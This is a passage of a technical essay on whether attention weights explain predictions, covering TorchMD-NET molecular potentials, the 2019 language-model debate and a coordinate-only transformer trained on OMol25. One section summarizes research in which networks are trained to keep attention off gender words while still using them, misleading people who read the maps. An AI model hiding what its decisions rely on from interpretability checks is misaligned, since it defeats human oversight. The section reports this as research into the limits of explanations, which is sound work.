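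Displaced carbons and oxygens got more attention than those at rest in all three models. Displaced hydrogens got more attention in the ANI-1 model but less in the QM9 model. Thölke and De Fabritiis conclude that the energies in QM9 probably "do not depend strongly on the exact location of hydrogen atoms".

The aspirin model's result is unclear because the TorchMD-NET paper describes it in two ways. The main text reports that only the ANI-1 model attends more to displaced hydrogen. The appendix reports higher attention for displaced hydrogen in the models trained off equilibrium, which would include the aspirin model. Both can be true if the appendix compares the aspirin model with the QM9 model, rather than displaced hydrogens with resting ones. Either way, only the ANI-1 model shows a clear rise for hydrogen.

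The aspirin model's behavior is also hard to predict, because it was trained on 950 snapshots of one molecule and is tested on thousands of others.

Because the scores are normalized, the displaced atom's score also goes up if its own weights stay the same and the weights on the other atoms shrink. Comparing the atom's raw weights before and after the displacement would show whether they had increased.

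### Training without hydrogen

As further support, they deleted all the hydrogens from two datasets and trained new models on what was left.

| Prediction | Error with hydrogen | Error without hydrogen |
|---|---|---|
| QM9 energy | 6.37 meV | 20.83 meV |
| Aspirin energy | 5.33 meV | 137.59 meV |
| Aspirin forces | 10.67 meV/Å | 433.99 meV/Å |

The error roughly tripled on QM9 but rose about 26-fold for aspirin's energy and 41-fold for its forces. This fits the attention results, in which hydrogen got little weight after training on QM9 and much more after training on moving molecules.

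But retraining measures how much information the data lose, and the loss is easy to explain without looking inside any network. At equilibrium, the other atoms mostly determine where the hydrogens are. For example, a carbon with two neighbours at single-bond distance normally carries two hydrogens in predictable positions. In a simulation, the hydrogens vibrate, so their positions at any moment are hard to predict from those of the carbons and oxygens.

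A rough estimate shows how much error comes from leaving out the hydrogens. Aspirin has eight, each able to move in three directions, so together they behave roughly like 24 independent springs. At 500 K, the temperature Smith and colleagues give for a similar set of simulations, the energy stored in 24 springs typically differs from its average by about 120 meV. Even a perfect model given only the carbons and oxygens would be wrong by about that much, and the retrained network's error was 138 meV. Almost any accurate potential would show a similar increase in error, whether or not it used attention.

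The original network is not part of this comparison, but we can reasonably infer that it uses the hydrogens somehow, because it beats that limit by a wide margin. This inference would hold even if the network's attention weights were tiny for every hydrogen.

### What speaks for the authors' reading

The results are more convincing together than individually. The models' maps differ on the same molecules, and in the direction physics suggests. Hydrogen's exact position matters for a molecule in motion, and hydrogen gets more attention in models trained on distorted molecules. In their conference summary of *Equivariant Transformers for Neural Network based Molecular Potentials*, Thölke and de Fabritiis describe the models as having learned chemical representations of the underlying data.

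The most convincing result is that displacing a hydrogen raised attention in one model and lowered it in another. The cutoff is the same function in every model, so if attention reflected only the distances between atoms, the displacement should have had similar effects in every model. Something in the trained parameters must therefore differ. It's much less certain that this difference reflects what each model's predicted energy depends on.

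### The energy cost of moving a hydrogen

The claim about QM9 energies can be checked against basic chemistry. Near its resting length, a bond behaves like a spring, and EasySpin's *Molecular vibrations* gives the energy of stretching it by x as ½kx², where the force constant k measures its stiffness. The constant follows from the frequency ω at which the bond vibrates and the reduced mass μ of its two atoms, as k = μω². In *Dynamics Calculations of the Flexibility and Vibrational Spectrum of the Linear Alkane* (2024), Qu, Houston and colleagues study an alkane whose carbon–hydrogen bonds vibrate at about 2,850 to 2,980 cm⁻¹, which puts k between about 450 and 490 N/m. For CH₂ groups in zinc compounds, *Neutron Diffraction and Spectroscopic Studies of Intramolecular Tetrel Bonds* gives calculated values above 500 N/m. With a round 500, moving a hydrogen 0.4 Å along its bond costs

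½ × 500 N/m × (0.4 × 10⁻¹⁰ m)² = 4.0 × 10⁻¹⁹ J ≈ 2.5 eV.

When an atom moves in a random direction, only the component of the movement along the bond stretches it. The squared cosine of the angle between the movement and the bond averages one third over all directions, so the average stretching energy is about 0.8 eV. Bending the bond takes additional energy.

At this distance, real bonds are easier to stretch and harder to compress than perfect springs. The Morse curve, a standard formula for bond energies, accounts for this. With a typical bond depth of 4.5 eV, it gives 1.2 eV for pulling the hydrogen out by 0.4 Å and 5.5 eV for pushing it in. The average energy over all directions is about 0.9 eV, so the simple estimate is still reasonable.

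That is at least 130 times the QM9 model's typical error of 6 meV, so a molecule's energy clearly depends on where its hydrogens are. It depends even more on where its carbons are. Moving a carbon with four bonds of similar stiffness would take about four times as much energy, so ranking carbon above hydrogen is not unreasonable.

QM9, however, contains no energies for displaced hydrogens. Smith and colleagues plotted the distances between atoms in equilibrium and distorted molecules and found that even 1% of their distorted set covers large ranges of distance that are absent from the equilibrium data. A network can therefore predict QM9 energies to within a few meV without learning how much the energy rises when a hydrogen is pulled out of place. The TorchMD-NET paper's claim is defensible if it means that QM9 doesn't teach a model the size of this rise. Whether the paper's QM9 model underestimates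 the rise is a separate question, which reporting the predicted energies would have answered.

A displacement of 0.4 Å is large even for ANI-1. Smith and colleagues' recipe gives a molecule of N atoms at most (3/2)N·k_B·T of vibrational energy, where k_B is Boltzmann's constant and T is the temperature setting. For heptane, with 23 atoms at 600 K, this is about 1.8 eV, shared among 63 vibrations, so the recipe will seldom put 0.8 eV into moving a single hydrogen. The test therefore takes all three models outside their usual data, as masking does, and both their energies and their attention weights are extrapolations.

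### Other reasons for the weights to change

The attention formula depends directly on distance, so moving an atom normally changes the weights, even in an untrained network. The table shows the attention weight and the Morse curve energy for a carbon attending to a hydrogen, with the score fixed at 2 so that only the cutoff term changes.

| Carbon–hydrogen distance | Cutoff φ | Attention weight | Energy above the minimum |
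|---|---|---|---|
| 0.69 Å (pushed in) | 0.95 | 1.68 | 5.5 eV |
| 1.09 Å (at rest) | 0.89 | 1.56 | 0 eV |
| 1.49 Å (pulled out) | 0.80 | 1.40 | 1.2 eV |

The weight rises in one direction and falls in the other, but the energy rises in both. In a real network, the score also changes, because the filter D depends on the distance too. That effect may be much larger, and it can raise or lower the weight.

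Testing an untrained network would show how much of the response comes from the formula alone. Thölke and De Fabritiis don't report such a test, nor do they repeat theirs with models trained from different random starting points. Without these controls, we can't tell whether a rise for carbon or a fall for hydrogen is unusual.

*Charge density-supervised real-space representations for atomistic energy prediction* (2026) includes a partial control of this kind, for a model of iron carbide containing hydrogen. The model's attention runs over sample points in space rather than atoms, and the largest weights are around the hydrogen. The paper tracks how the weights change during training and uses this to argue that distance from the hydrogen doesn't determine them on its own. This is a good way to separate learning from geometry, but it doesn't show how much the predicted energy depends on the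 weights.

Much of the information in TorchMD-NET also bypasses the attention weights. Besides its ordinary vector of numbers, each atom carries a set of arrows in space, v, which let the network keep track of directions. The network multiplies the sender's value vector by another distance filter and splits the result into three parts, s¹, s² and s³. It then forms two sums:

yᵢ = O(Σⱼ Aᵢⱼ s³ᵢⱼ)

wᵢ = Σⱼ (s¹ᵢⱼ vⱼ + s²ᵢⱼ (rᵢ − rⱼ) / ‖rᵢ − rⱼ‖)

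The attention weight A appears only in the first sum, where O is a learned matrix. The second sum updates the arrows using the direction from one atom to the other, without an attention weight, and the arrows later feed back into the numbers that determine the energy. A public copy of the layer's code, gzhong's *PreMode / model /module /attention.py*, also multiplies only one of the three parts by the weight. If a displaced hydrogen affected the energy only through the second sum, an attention map would not show it.

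Information also passes between atoms before the first attention layer. The network gives each atom a description of its neighbours, built from their elements and distances, so a carbon's vector already contains information about a nearby hydrogen.

Both paths are useful to the model. When Thölke and De Fabritiis removed the neighbour description and retrained, the error on QM9 rose from 6.24 to 6.60 meV. Removing the arrows raised it to 6.64 meV, but for aspirin the energy error rose from 5.37 to 13.23 meV and the force error from 11.05 to 30.27 meV/Å. The path without attention weights therefore seems to matter most for molecules in motion, and those are also the molecules for which Thölke and De Fabritiis read the attention on hydrogen as a sign of importance. These models were retrained, like the ones with missing hydrogens, so they can't show how much the original network used each path.

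Attention rollout is a poor fit for these weights as well, because they aren't shares of information. With negative weights, two routes from the same atom can contribute 0.06 and −0.06 and cancel, and two negative weights along one route multiply to a positive score. Taking absolute values at the end doesn't recover what cancelled. The size of the weights is also a problem. If every row of attention sums to 3, averaging with the identity matrix gives rows that sum to 2, and multiplying six such layers gives rows that sum to 64. Attention then outweighs the residual connection in the final score. In a model with smaller weights, the reverse happens, so the balance between the two differs from model to model.

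### Forces as a measure of sensitivity

Researchers still read attention in interatomic potentials as a measure of influence. *Knowing when to trust machine-learned interatomic potentials* (2026) uses attention to explain why a separate network flags some energy predictions as unreliable. It describes atoms that receive high attention as having "disproportionate influence" on the vector on which that decision is based, but presents the result as a qualitative illustration.

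For the energy itself, a potential already supplies a much more direct measure. TorchMD-NET computes the force on atom i as

Fᵢ = −∂E/∂rᵢ,

the exact derivative of its predicted energy with respect to the atom's position. The derivative covers every path through the network, including the arrows and the neighbour description, and needs no rule for combining heads or layers. It's cheap, too: for 50 molecules, the smaller model takes 9.4 ms to predict the energies and 39 ms with forces. The QM9 and ANI-1 models didn't train on forces, but they can be differentiated in the same way.

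Forces at equilibrium can't be used to rank atoms, because the correct force on every atom is zero there even though the energy still depends on all of them. For the carbon–hydrogen spring, the force is −kx, which is zero at rest and has a magnitude of about 12.5 eV/Å after a displacement of 0.4 Å. At the bottom of the well, the energy has zero slope but still has curvature k. *The QCML dataset* used this to check geometries with zero force, moving the atoms by 0.001 Å and discarding any geometry whose energy did not rise. Measuring a model's sensitivity near equilibrium therefore requires the second derivative or an actual displacement.

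The QM9 model's own forces would also be informative, because the model learned energies only at relaxed geometries and nothing in its training required the predicted forces to be zero there. Large predicted forces on the hydrogens would mean that the model's energy is sensitive to their positions, but incorrectly, since the true forces at those geometries are zero.

A force also measures only the response to moving an atom. A model can rely on an atom's element or presence too, and testing that requires changing the element or removing the atom.

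### A better displacement test

The most important addition would be to report, alongside the change in attention for each displaced atom, the change in the model's predicted energy and the true change from a quantum-chemical calculation. The calculation should use the same method as the model's training data, since QM9, MD17 and ANI-1 were computed with different methods. All three models should also have the same size and number of layers.

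It would help to test smaller displacements, such as 0.05, 0.1 and 0.2 Å, as well as 0.4 Å, because the smallest ones stay closer to the training data. Each atom should be moved both towards and away from its neighbour, and the two results reported separately, because averaging over random directions can hide an attention weight that rises in one direction and falls in the other.

Some movements should be large but change the energy only slightly. Turning one CH₃ group of ethane by about 22 degrees moves three hydrogens by 0.4 Å each and raises the energy by only about 0.04 eV, compared with 1.2 eV or more for moving one hydrogen the same distance along its bond. If attention follows importance for the energy, it should change far more in the second case. But attention that only follows distance could show the same pattern, because turning the group doesn't change the length of its carbon–hydrogen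 bonds. The comparison therefore needs untrained networks, and ideally networks trained on shuffled energies, with several random starts of each. A trained model's attention should predict the energy change better than the attention in these networks does, and better than the change in distance alone.

To find out whether the weights themselves matter, researchers can move the atom and hold the weights still. Let E(r, A) be the energy the network computes for positions r when its attention weights are set to A, and let r′ be the positions after the displacement. The full change in energy is

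E(r′, A(r′)) − E(r, A(r)),

and the part that depends on the weights having changed is

E(r′, A(r′)) − E(r′, A(r)).

If the first is large and the second close to zero, the model responds to the atom, but the change in its attention contributes almost nothing to that response. The method uses the weights of each layer and head directly, so it avoids rollout. It would also suit newer potentials such as *MatRIS* (2026), which computes separate attention weights for each entry of an atom's vector and so has no single weight per pair of atoms to plot.

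For hydrogen in the QM9 model, the predicted energy alone would largely show whether the drop in attention is misleading. If the predicted energy barely changes after a displacement of 0.4 Å, the model is insensitive to hydrogen's position, as the drop in attention suggests. If it rises by close to the true increase of 0.8 eV, the model relies on hydrogen's position even though attention to hydrogen fell.

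## The dispute over attention as explanation in language models

The usual argument against attention maps in chemistry comes from research on language, where a dispute about them began in 2019. Most of the early experiments used recurrent networks rather than transformers. A recurrent network goes through a text word by word and updates a running state, so the vector for each word also carries information about the words around it. An attention layer on top gives each word t one weight αₜ, adds up the word vectors hₜ in proportion, and passes the sum to an output layer:

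ŷ = σ(θ · Σₜ αₜhₜ)

Here θ is a learned vector and σ turns the result into a probability. Each text has a single set of attention weights, and only the output layer comes after them. Attention should therefore be easier to use as an explanation here than in a transformer with dozens of heads.

### Different weights, same prediction

Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, argued that if attention weights explain a prediction, they should agree with other measures of importance, and changing the weights should change the prediction. They tested both conditions on recurrent networks trained for tasks such as rating film reviews, detecting diabetes in hospital records and answering questions.

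To test agreement, they compared the attention weights with the output's gradient for each word and with the change in output after removing the word. They used Kendall's τ, which compares two rankings pair by pair:

τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in opposite order) / all pairs

The average τ ranged from 0.08 to 0.47 for gradients and from 0.05 to 0.44 for removal. For film reviews, the average for gradients was 0.37, which means the two rankings put roughly two thirds of word pairs in the same order, compared with half expected by chance.

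A long text has many unimportant words, and their arbitrary ranking can lower τ. Jain and Wallace acknowledge this, but it can't be the whole explanation, because gradients and removal generally agreed with each other better than either did with attention. When Jain and Wallace replaced the recurrent layer with a simple layer that processes each word separately, the average τ between attention and gradients rose to between 0.48 and 0.84. Much of the disagreement therefore seems to arise because the recurrent layer mixes information between words before the attention layer.

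They then changed the attention weights of trained networks and kept everything else fixed. One network gave a film review a probability of 0.01 of being positive, with high attention on the word "waste". Shuffling the weights changed the output by a median of only 0.006. They also searched for weights that differed as much as possible from the originals but barely changed the output, and found a set that highlighted "was" instead and still gave 0.01. The diabetes task was a partial exception. When the network predicted that a patient had diabetes, a few words were decisive, and shuffling the weights changed the output a lot.

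The weights can matter so little because the number inside σ is a weighted average of the words' own scores, θ · hₜ, and those scores can be nearly equal. If three words have scores of −4.5, −4.6 and −4.7, any weights that add up to 1 give a probability between 0.009 and 0.011. Scores end up this close when the recurrent layer has already spread the evidence over all the word vectors. The same could happen in a molecular model that pools its atoms at the end, if several layers of mixing have left evidence of toxicity in every atom's vector.

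### Deleting the highest weights

Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, tested a weaker claim, that the weights correctly rank the importance of the vectors entering the attention layer, regardless of how those vectors relate to the original words. They set the highest weight to zero, rescaled the others to add up to 1, and checked whether the predicted class changed.

In the main network tested, the final attention layer assigns weights to sentences. Deleting the sentence with the highest weight changed the decision for 9.2% of questions on Yahoo Answers, 14.4% of IMDB film reviews, 10.3% of Amazon reviews and 10.4% of Yelp reviews. Deleting a random other sentence changed only about 2 to 5% of decisions. The highest weight therefore gives some indication of which sentence matters, but in most texts deleting that sentence does not change the decision.

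Redundancy could explain many of these cases. A question about football may mention sport in several sentences, and any one of them may be enough to classify it. Similarly, a model that relies on nitro groups might still classify a molecule with two of them as mutagenic after one is removed.

Another of their tests is harder to explain this way. They deleted items in order of attention until the decision changed, then repeated this in order of the gradient with respect to each weight. If attention gave the best ranking, its order should need the fewest deletions. But in every network with a recurrent or convolutional layer before the attention, the gradient order needed fewer deletions at least 1.6 times as often as the attention order. In networks without such a layer, attention did about as well as the gradient or better, which again suggests that mixing is the cause.

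### The reply: an explanation, not the only one

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted the weak correlations but rejected the conclusion Jain and Wallace drew from the altered weights. A network learns its attention layer together with its other layers, but Jain and Wallace had replaced the weights separately for each text, with weights that no trained network had produced. Wiegreffe and Pinter also argued that attention provides "*an* explanation; not *the* explanation", so finding a second set of weights doesn't make the first one wrong.

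They first checked whether the networks needed attention by training them with equal weights on every word. On two news datasets the score barely changed (0.964 against 0.960, and 0.942 against 0.934), so they dropped both datasets. They wrote, "Attention is not explanation if you don't need it". They also trained eight networks from different random starting points. The weights were fairly stable for film review sentences, but varied a lot for patients without diabetes, even without tampering.

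Their main experiment trained a new network to imitate the original's predictions while moving its attention away from the original's. The training loss for each text was

L = difference between the predictions − λ × difference between the attention weights

where a larger λ pushes the weights further apart. They then took the weights from the original and from the imitator and imposed them on a much simpler model that processes each word separately. The table shows F1 scores, a measure of accuracy that runs from 0 to 1, with λ = 0.001.

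| Dataset | Original network | Imitator with different attention | Simple model with the original's weights | Simple model with the imitator's weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 0.775 | 0.690 | 0.753 | 0.503 |
| Anemia | 0.938 | 0.938 | 0.931 | 0.932 |
| SST (film review sentences) | 0.831 | 0.815 | 0.824 | 0.592 |
| IMDb (film reviews) | 0.902 | 0.905 | 0.905 | 0.700 |

On IMDb, the imitator performed as well as the original with very different attention. A trained network can therefore produce the kind of alternative attention weights that Jain and Wallace had constructed by hand, although Wiegreffe and Pinter found that the handmade changes had exaggerated how much the weights can vary without affecting the predictions. On Diabetes, keeping the score at 0.775 required a smaller λ.

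The simple model did much worse with the imitator's weights on three of the four datasets. Wiegreffe and Pinter conclude that ordinary attention learns something meaningful about which words matter. This is fair as a claim about the words, since the original's weights fall on words that are informative by themselves, but it doesn't show that the original network depends on those weights. The imitator scored 0.905 on IMDb without them, presumably because its recurrent layer had carried the evidence to other words.

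Wiegreffe and Pinter concede that their results should make anyone looking for one true, faithful account of a prediction cautious. It is unclear how far the imitation result extends. *Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective* (2022) reports that the same training failed to produce different attention weights on question answering and on judging whether one sentence follows from another. This failure doesn't prove that no such weights exist, but it is a reason not to generalize from classification to other tasks.

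### Networks trained to hide what they use

Pruthi, Gupta and colleagues (2019), in *Learning to Deceive with Attention-Based Explanations*, trained networks to keep their attention off chosen words. They added a penalty to the training loss,

R = −λ log(1 − total attention on the chosen words),

which grows as those words receive more weight. One task was to tell surgeons from other physicians by their biographies, in data where gender was a useful clue. The chosen words were gender indicators such as "Ms." and "he".

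They included BERT, a transformer, and blocked attention between the chosen words and the rest of the text, so that only the summary token could draw on both. With the penalty, average attention on the gender words fell from 13.9% to 0.01%, while accuracy stayed at 97.2%. Accuracy was 95.0% when the text didn't include those words. The contrast was larger in a simpler task, identifying a person's gender from pronouns. BERT's attention on the pronouns fell from 80.8% to less than 0.001%, but its accuracy was still 99.9%, compared with 72.8% without the pronouns.

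Attention maps also misled people. Pruthi and colleagues showed three graduate students predictions from two recurrent networks, with the words coloured by attention. Both networks used gender and were about 96% accurate, but the students thought gender had influenced 66% of the ordinary network's predictions and none of the predictions from the network trained to hide its use of gender.

The networks used the pronouns in more than one way despite giving them little attention. After training the recurrent network, the researchers set its attention on pronouns to exactly zero, and it still identified gender correctly more than 99% of the time, because the recurrent layer had already passed the information into the vectors for neighbouring words. A network without a recurrent layer couldn't do this, so its accuracy dropped to about 50% in the same test. It had learned longer vectors for the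 pronouns, which made up for their tiny attention weights.

These results show that low attention on an atom can't rule out that the model relies on it. An oxygen can have a weight near zero while the representation of the carbon next to it carries information about the oxygen. The results don't show that ordinary attention maps are misleading, because nobody trains a solubility model with this kind of penalty.

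### What changes in a transformer

Pruthi and colleagues' longer vectors work because a word's attention weight can differ from its contribution, a gap that Kobayashi and colleagues measured in BERT. In the same measurements, common words had shorter vectors (a rank correlation of 0.75 between a word's rarity and its vector length), while attention weights were almost unrelated to frequency (0.06). If a molecular transformer likewise gave carbon atoms shorter vectors because they are so common, a map of the attention weights would not show their reduced contribution.

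This gap also affects Serrano and Smith's deletion test. The following example uses invented numbers, leaves out hydrogens and reduces each value to a single number. A transformer's update to the CH₂ carbon of ethanol is 0.07 + 0.40 + 0.05 = 0.52.

| Sending atom | Attention weight | Value | Contribution | Update after deleting the weight and rescaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CH₃ carbon | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.07 | 1.50 |
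| Oxygen | 0.2 | 2.0 | 0.40 | 0.15 |
| CH₂ carbon | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.52 |

Oxygen supplies 77% of the update even though, as in hydrogen cyanide, another atom receives the most attention. The deletion test in the last column again ranks the CH₃ carbon first. Deleting an atom with weight α and value v changes the update u by α(u − v)/(1 − α), so deleting a highly weighted atom has a large effect even if that atom contributes almost nothing. Their test therefore tends to favour highly weighted items, which makes attention's poor results on it more striking.

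Kobayashi and colleagues score each input word by the length of its weighted value vector. They tested this measure on a German-to-English translation model by matching each English word to the German word with the highest score. In the best layer, the error was 29.8% with attention weights alone and 25.0% with their measure. The test compares these matches with a human-made reference, so it measures plausibility. Vector length also ignores direction, so two large contributions that cancel out would both get high scores.

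Brunner, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *On Identifiability in Transformers*, asked when different attention weights give exactly the same output. Acetone, which has a CH₃ group on either side of a central carbon, is a simple example. Suppose both CH₃ carbons have the value 0.5 and the central carbon's attention weight on each is 0.3. Together they contribute 0.3 to its update. Weights of 0.6 and 0 also contribute 0.3, so the update and everything the model computes from it stay the same. But an attention map would show two equally dark carbons with the first weights, and one dark and one white with the second.

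Whether a model could produce the lopsided map depends on its input. In a plain bond-graph model, the two carbons are equivalent, so they have the same key and value, and softmax must give them equal weights. This is an instance of Wiegreffe and Pinter's objection. *More Identifiable yet Equally Performant Transformers for Text Classification* (2021) includes the objection in a definition that counts alternative weights only if the head's own computation can produce them. In the SMILES string CC(=O)C, however, the carbons are at different positions, so their keys can differ even if their values are the same, which makes the lopsided map possible.

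A model can also produce the same output while relying on different atoms. If we delete the second carbon's value and keep the weights fixed, the update falls by 0.15 with equal weights but stays the same with the lopsided ones. Each map is accurate for its own version of the computation, which supports the view that two different attention maps can both be explanations.

Brunner and colleagues prove that alternatives like these always exist once a text is long enough. With n tokens and value vectors of d entries, there are at least n − d − 1 independent ways to move attention without changing the head's output. BERT's value vectors have 64 entries per head, so the guarantee starts at 66 tokens, and most drug molecules have fewer non-hydrogen atoms than that. But in a head with 16-entry value vectors, aspirin with its hydrogens (21 atoms) would have at least four such alternatives. The proof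 doesn't show that the head's queries and keys could produce them, so the objection from the acetone example applies here too.

Their remedy, called effective attention, subtracts the part of the weights that has no effect on the head's output. In BERT, this removes the peak of attention on the separator token in the middle layers. The corrected weights can be negative, which makes them awkward to read as shares. *On Explaining with Attention Matrices* (2024) proposes a different correction that keeps the weights positive and adding up to 1.

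The experiments differ in the networks they used and in what the researchers altered.

| Study | Networks | What the researchers did to the attention |
|---|---|---|
| Jain and Wallace | Mainly recurrent | Replaced the weights after training |
| Serrano and Smith | Recurrent, convolutional, and with no mixing | Deleted weights after training |
| Wiegreffe and Pinter | Recurrent | Trained networks to use different weights |
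| Pruthi and colleagues | Recurrent, BERT, and with no mixing | Trained networks to avoid chosen words |
| Kobayashi and colleagues | BERT and a translation transformer | Measured the vectors it multiplies |
| Brunner and colleagues | BERT | Proved that other weights can give the same output |

None of the first three papers tested a transformer, so their percentages and correlations don't carry over to molecular transformers, but the mechanism they identified probably does. Attention was least reliable when the network had mixed its inputs beforehand, and a transformer mixes its tokens again in every layer. Brunner and colleagues found that in BERT, the share of a token's vector that comes from the token itself shrinks steadily with depth, though it usually remains the largest single share.

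### The case for attention

Attention weights still have an advantage over explanation methods that fit a separate, simpler model to imitate the network, because the weights are part of the network's own computation. Together with the values, they determine exactly what each head sends to each atom in the attention step.

Attention weights also require no extra computation, because the network produces them with every prediction. A gradient takes a backward pass, and masking takes one extra run per atom. The difference is trivial for a single small molecule, but it matters for someone screening millions.

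The strongest argument is that the weights limit which atoms can exchange information. If the weight from oxygen to a carbon is zero, none of oxygen's value reaches that carbon through that head in that step. More generally, an atom's contribution can't exceed its weight times the length of its value vector. In the ethanol example, where no value vector is longer than 2.0, an atom with a weight of 0.01 could contribute at most 0.02. Low weights are therefore more informative than high ones, if the lengths of the value vectors are known. However, the limit covers only one step, and oxygen's information may have reached the carbon in an earlier layer or may arrive through another atom.

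The critics' own experiments also offer some support for attention as explanation. Attention agreed fairly well with gradients when each vector represented a single word, and deleting the sentence with the most attention had a larger effect than deleting a random one. Results for GAtt, the path-based score for graph attention networks, suggest that attention weights can be much more useful when the scoring method follows the model's computation.

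### What later work accepts

In *Is Attention Explanation?*, Bibal, Cardon and colleagues (2022) surveyed the papers that followed. They stress that plausibility and faithfulness need separate tests, and that whether attention explains a prediction depends on the task. Vashishth and colleagues, whom they cite, found that in recurrent networks that classify a single text, attention works like a simple gate and does not explain the prediction. But altering the weights seriously harmed performance in translation, in tasks that compare two texts, and in networks built on self-attention, the kind transformers use. This gives some support to attention as an explanation in molecular transformers, though it shows only that the model needs its weights, not that the atom with the highest weight matters most.

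The survey also records a disagreement about attention's weak correlation with gradients, the one result that both sides had accepted in 2019. Neely and colleagues compared several established explanation methods, including integrated gradients, and found only slight agreement among them. If so, the weak correlation is little evidence of a problem specific to attention.

Since then, many researchers have turned from looking at the weights to intervening in the network. In *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention*, Kadem and Zheng (2026) argue that attention maps are useful for suggesting hypotheses, which researchers should then test by switching off heads. Some chemists now run such tests on models that generate SMILES.

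Attention maps alone may not show what information a language model uses. *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) examined a model that had been told to avoid a certain word and sometimes used it anyway. The share of attention on that word in the instruction was 0.011 when the model failed and 0.012 when it succeeded. The paper calls attention a "routing" signal rather than a direct indicator of information use. These figures are averages over heads, so a difference in one important head could have gone unnoticed.

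Kadem and Zheng point out that interventions have problems too. Switching off a head can put the network into a state that never occurs in normal use, one head may have several functions, and backup heads may take over when another is missing. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) addresses the first problem by defining scores as faithful only if they predict the effects of interventions to within a set tolerance and the model was trained to handle those interventions. By this standard, deleting atoms is a poor test for a model trained only on complete molecules, but a fairer one for a model trained with some atoms hidden.

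Researchers also have to choose what to replace a head's output with. *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026) compares setting the output to zero with replacing it by its average on contrasting inputs. The two methods can give different results because other parts of the network may preserve an effect when the head's output is zero but not when it carries a conflicting signal. The paper therefore uses both methods, and it doesn't assume that the scores of individual heads add up to the effect of changing them together.

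## Attention and distance in a transformer given only coordinates

Attention in TorchMD-NET falls with distance partly because the formula for each weight contains a distance filter and a cutoff, so the decay alone is little evidence of what the model has learned. Kreiman and colleagues avoided this problem by training a transformer with no bond graph, cutoff or distance term. They took the architecture of the language model LLaMA2, removed the encoding of word order, left the attention formula unchanged, and gave the model each atom's element and coordinates. Before training, a head's query and key matrices are random, so the head is as likely to favour distant atoms as near ones. Any consistent decay must therefore come from training.

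The model is accurate enough to be worth examining. It has about a billion parameters and was trained on OMol25, a collection of quantum-chemical energies and forces for biomolecules, metal complexes and electrolytes. Its average error is 118 meV for energies and 18.4 meV/Å for forces. eSEN, a graph network with built-in physical rules that took about as much computation to train, is slightly worse on energies, at 130 meV, but clearly better on forces, at 13.0 meV/Å.

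It may seem odd that a dot product of a query and a key can measure distance, but the algebra is short:

‖rᵢ − rⱼ‖² = ‖rᵢ‖² + ‖rⱼ‖² − 2 rᵢ·rⱼ

The last term is already a dot product. The second term depends only on the sending atom j, so the network can store it in that atom's key. The first term is the same for every sender, so softmax cancels it. A head can therefore learn the score −σr², where r is the distance between the atoms. Softmax turns this score into weights proportional to exp(−σr²), a Gaussian, or bell curve, whose width depends on σ. Ellmen, Schneider and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers trained on proteins can learn to attend to Euclidean distance*, derived the same curve and found that queries and keys with five entries are enough for a good approximation in three dimensions.

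### How attention falls with distance

In the first nine layers of the OMol25 model, the tokens that hold atoms' positions give over 80% of their attention to one another. Kreiman and colleagues averaged the attention weights over many molecules and described their decay with distance as a power law. The exponent is near −2 in early layers, so doubling the distance cuts the average weight to about a quarter. In later layers it is near −1, so doubling the distance roughly halves the weight. The average weight stays flat beyond about 20 Å.

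Both exponents occur in electrostatics, where the energy of two charges falls as 1/r and the force between them as 1/r². But physics has many other power laws, so matching one is weak evidence unless theory predicts which one a given layer should follow.

In the later layers, much of the atoms' attention goes to other tokens, such as the one for the molecule's charge and the delimiters that mark where a part of the input begins or ends. In the first nine layers, those tokens put more than 60% of their attention on atom positions. Kreiman and colleagues suggest that these tokens collect information about the whole molecule, which then passes to the atoms. If so, information about an oxygen atom can reach a distant carbon through a delimiter. A plot of attention against distance can't show this route, because a delimiter has no position.

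Some heads depart completely from the average:

- A head in layer 1 puts almost all its weight on the nearest neighbour.
- A head in layer 8 favours the fourth-nearest neighbour.
- Another in layer 8 peaks at about 5 Å.
- A head in layer 6 gives more weight to atoms the further away they are.

The paper's largest model has 23 layers of 14 heads, so these are 4 of its 322 heads. The paper describes such patterns as apparently useful for predicting energies and forces, but reports no test of this by switching off the heads.

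### The radius that holds 90% of the attention

To compare atoms in different surroundings, Kreiman and colleagues defined an effective radius Rᵢ for each atom i. It is the smallest distance that contains 90% of the atom's attention:

Σ aᵢⱼ over atoms within Rᵢ ≥ 0.9 × Σ aᵢⱼ over all atoms

They compared this radius with two others, which they computed in the same way from the quantum-chemical output behind OMol25. Only the strength of each pair differs:

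| Reference | Strength of the pair i, j | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Short-range | Σ \|P̃μν\| over the orbitals μ of atom i and ν of atom j | How strongly electrons are shared between the atoms |
| Long-range | \|qᵢqⱼ\| / rᵢⱼ | The size of the electrostatic interaction between their partial charges q |

Here P̃ is the density matrix, which describes how electrons are spread over the atoms' orbitals. In early layers, the attention radius was close to the short-range reference and nearly the same for crowded and isolated atoms. In later layers, it grew as atoms became more isolated, in line with the electrostatic reference. The paper's first version had reported a clear increase averaged over the first nine layers. The paper concludes that the model adapts its range to each atom's surroundings.

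However, a fixed rule would produce much the same increase. Suppose an atom has neighbours at 1, 2, 4 and 8 Å, and attention always falls as 1/r. The weights are 0.53, 0.27, 0.13 and 0.07, and the radius is 4 Å because the first three add up to 0.93. If we double every distance, the weights stay the same and the radius becomes 8 Å without any adaptation by the model. The nearly constant radius in early layers is more informative because a plain power law would not produce it, although a Gaussian of fixed width could.

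The comparison also gives little information about individual atoms. If a carbon gives 0.6 of its attention to a nearby oxygen and 0.3 to a nitrogen slightly further away, swapping those two weights leaves the 90% radius unchanged. The electrostatic reference also ignores the signs of the charges, so it adds together the effects of a carbonyl group's positive carbon and negative oxygen on a distant atom, even though these effects largely cancel.

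### Energies with a known rule

For a real molecule, no one knows exactly how much each pair of atoms should contribute to the energy. Kreiman and colleagues therefore ran a separate test in which they defined the energy themselves:

E = Σ 1/rᵢⱼ^α over all pairs of atoms

They used α = 1, 2 and 4. Increasing a pair's separation from 2 Å to 4 Å lowers its contribution from 0.5 to 0.25 when α = 1, and from 0.0625 to 0.0039 when α = 4. They trained transformers on these energies, then fitted the attention weights to a curve of the same form to get a learned exponent for each model that could be compared with the true one.

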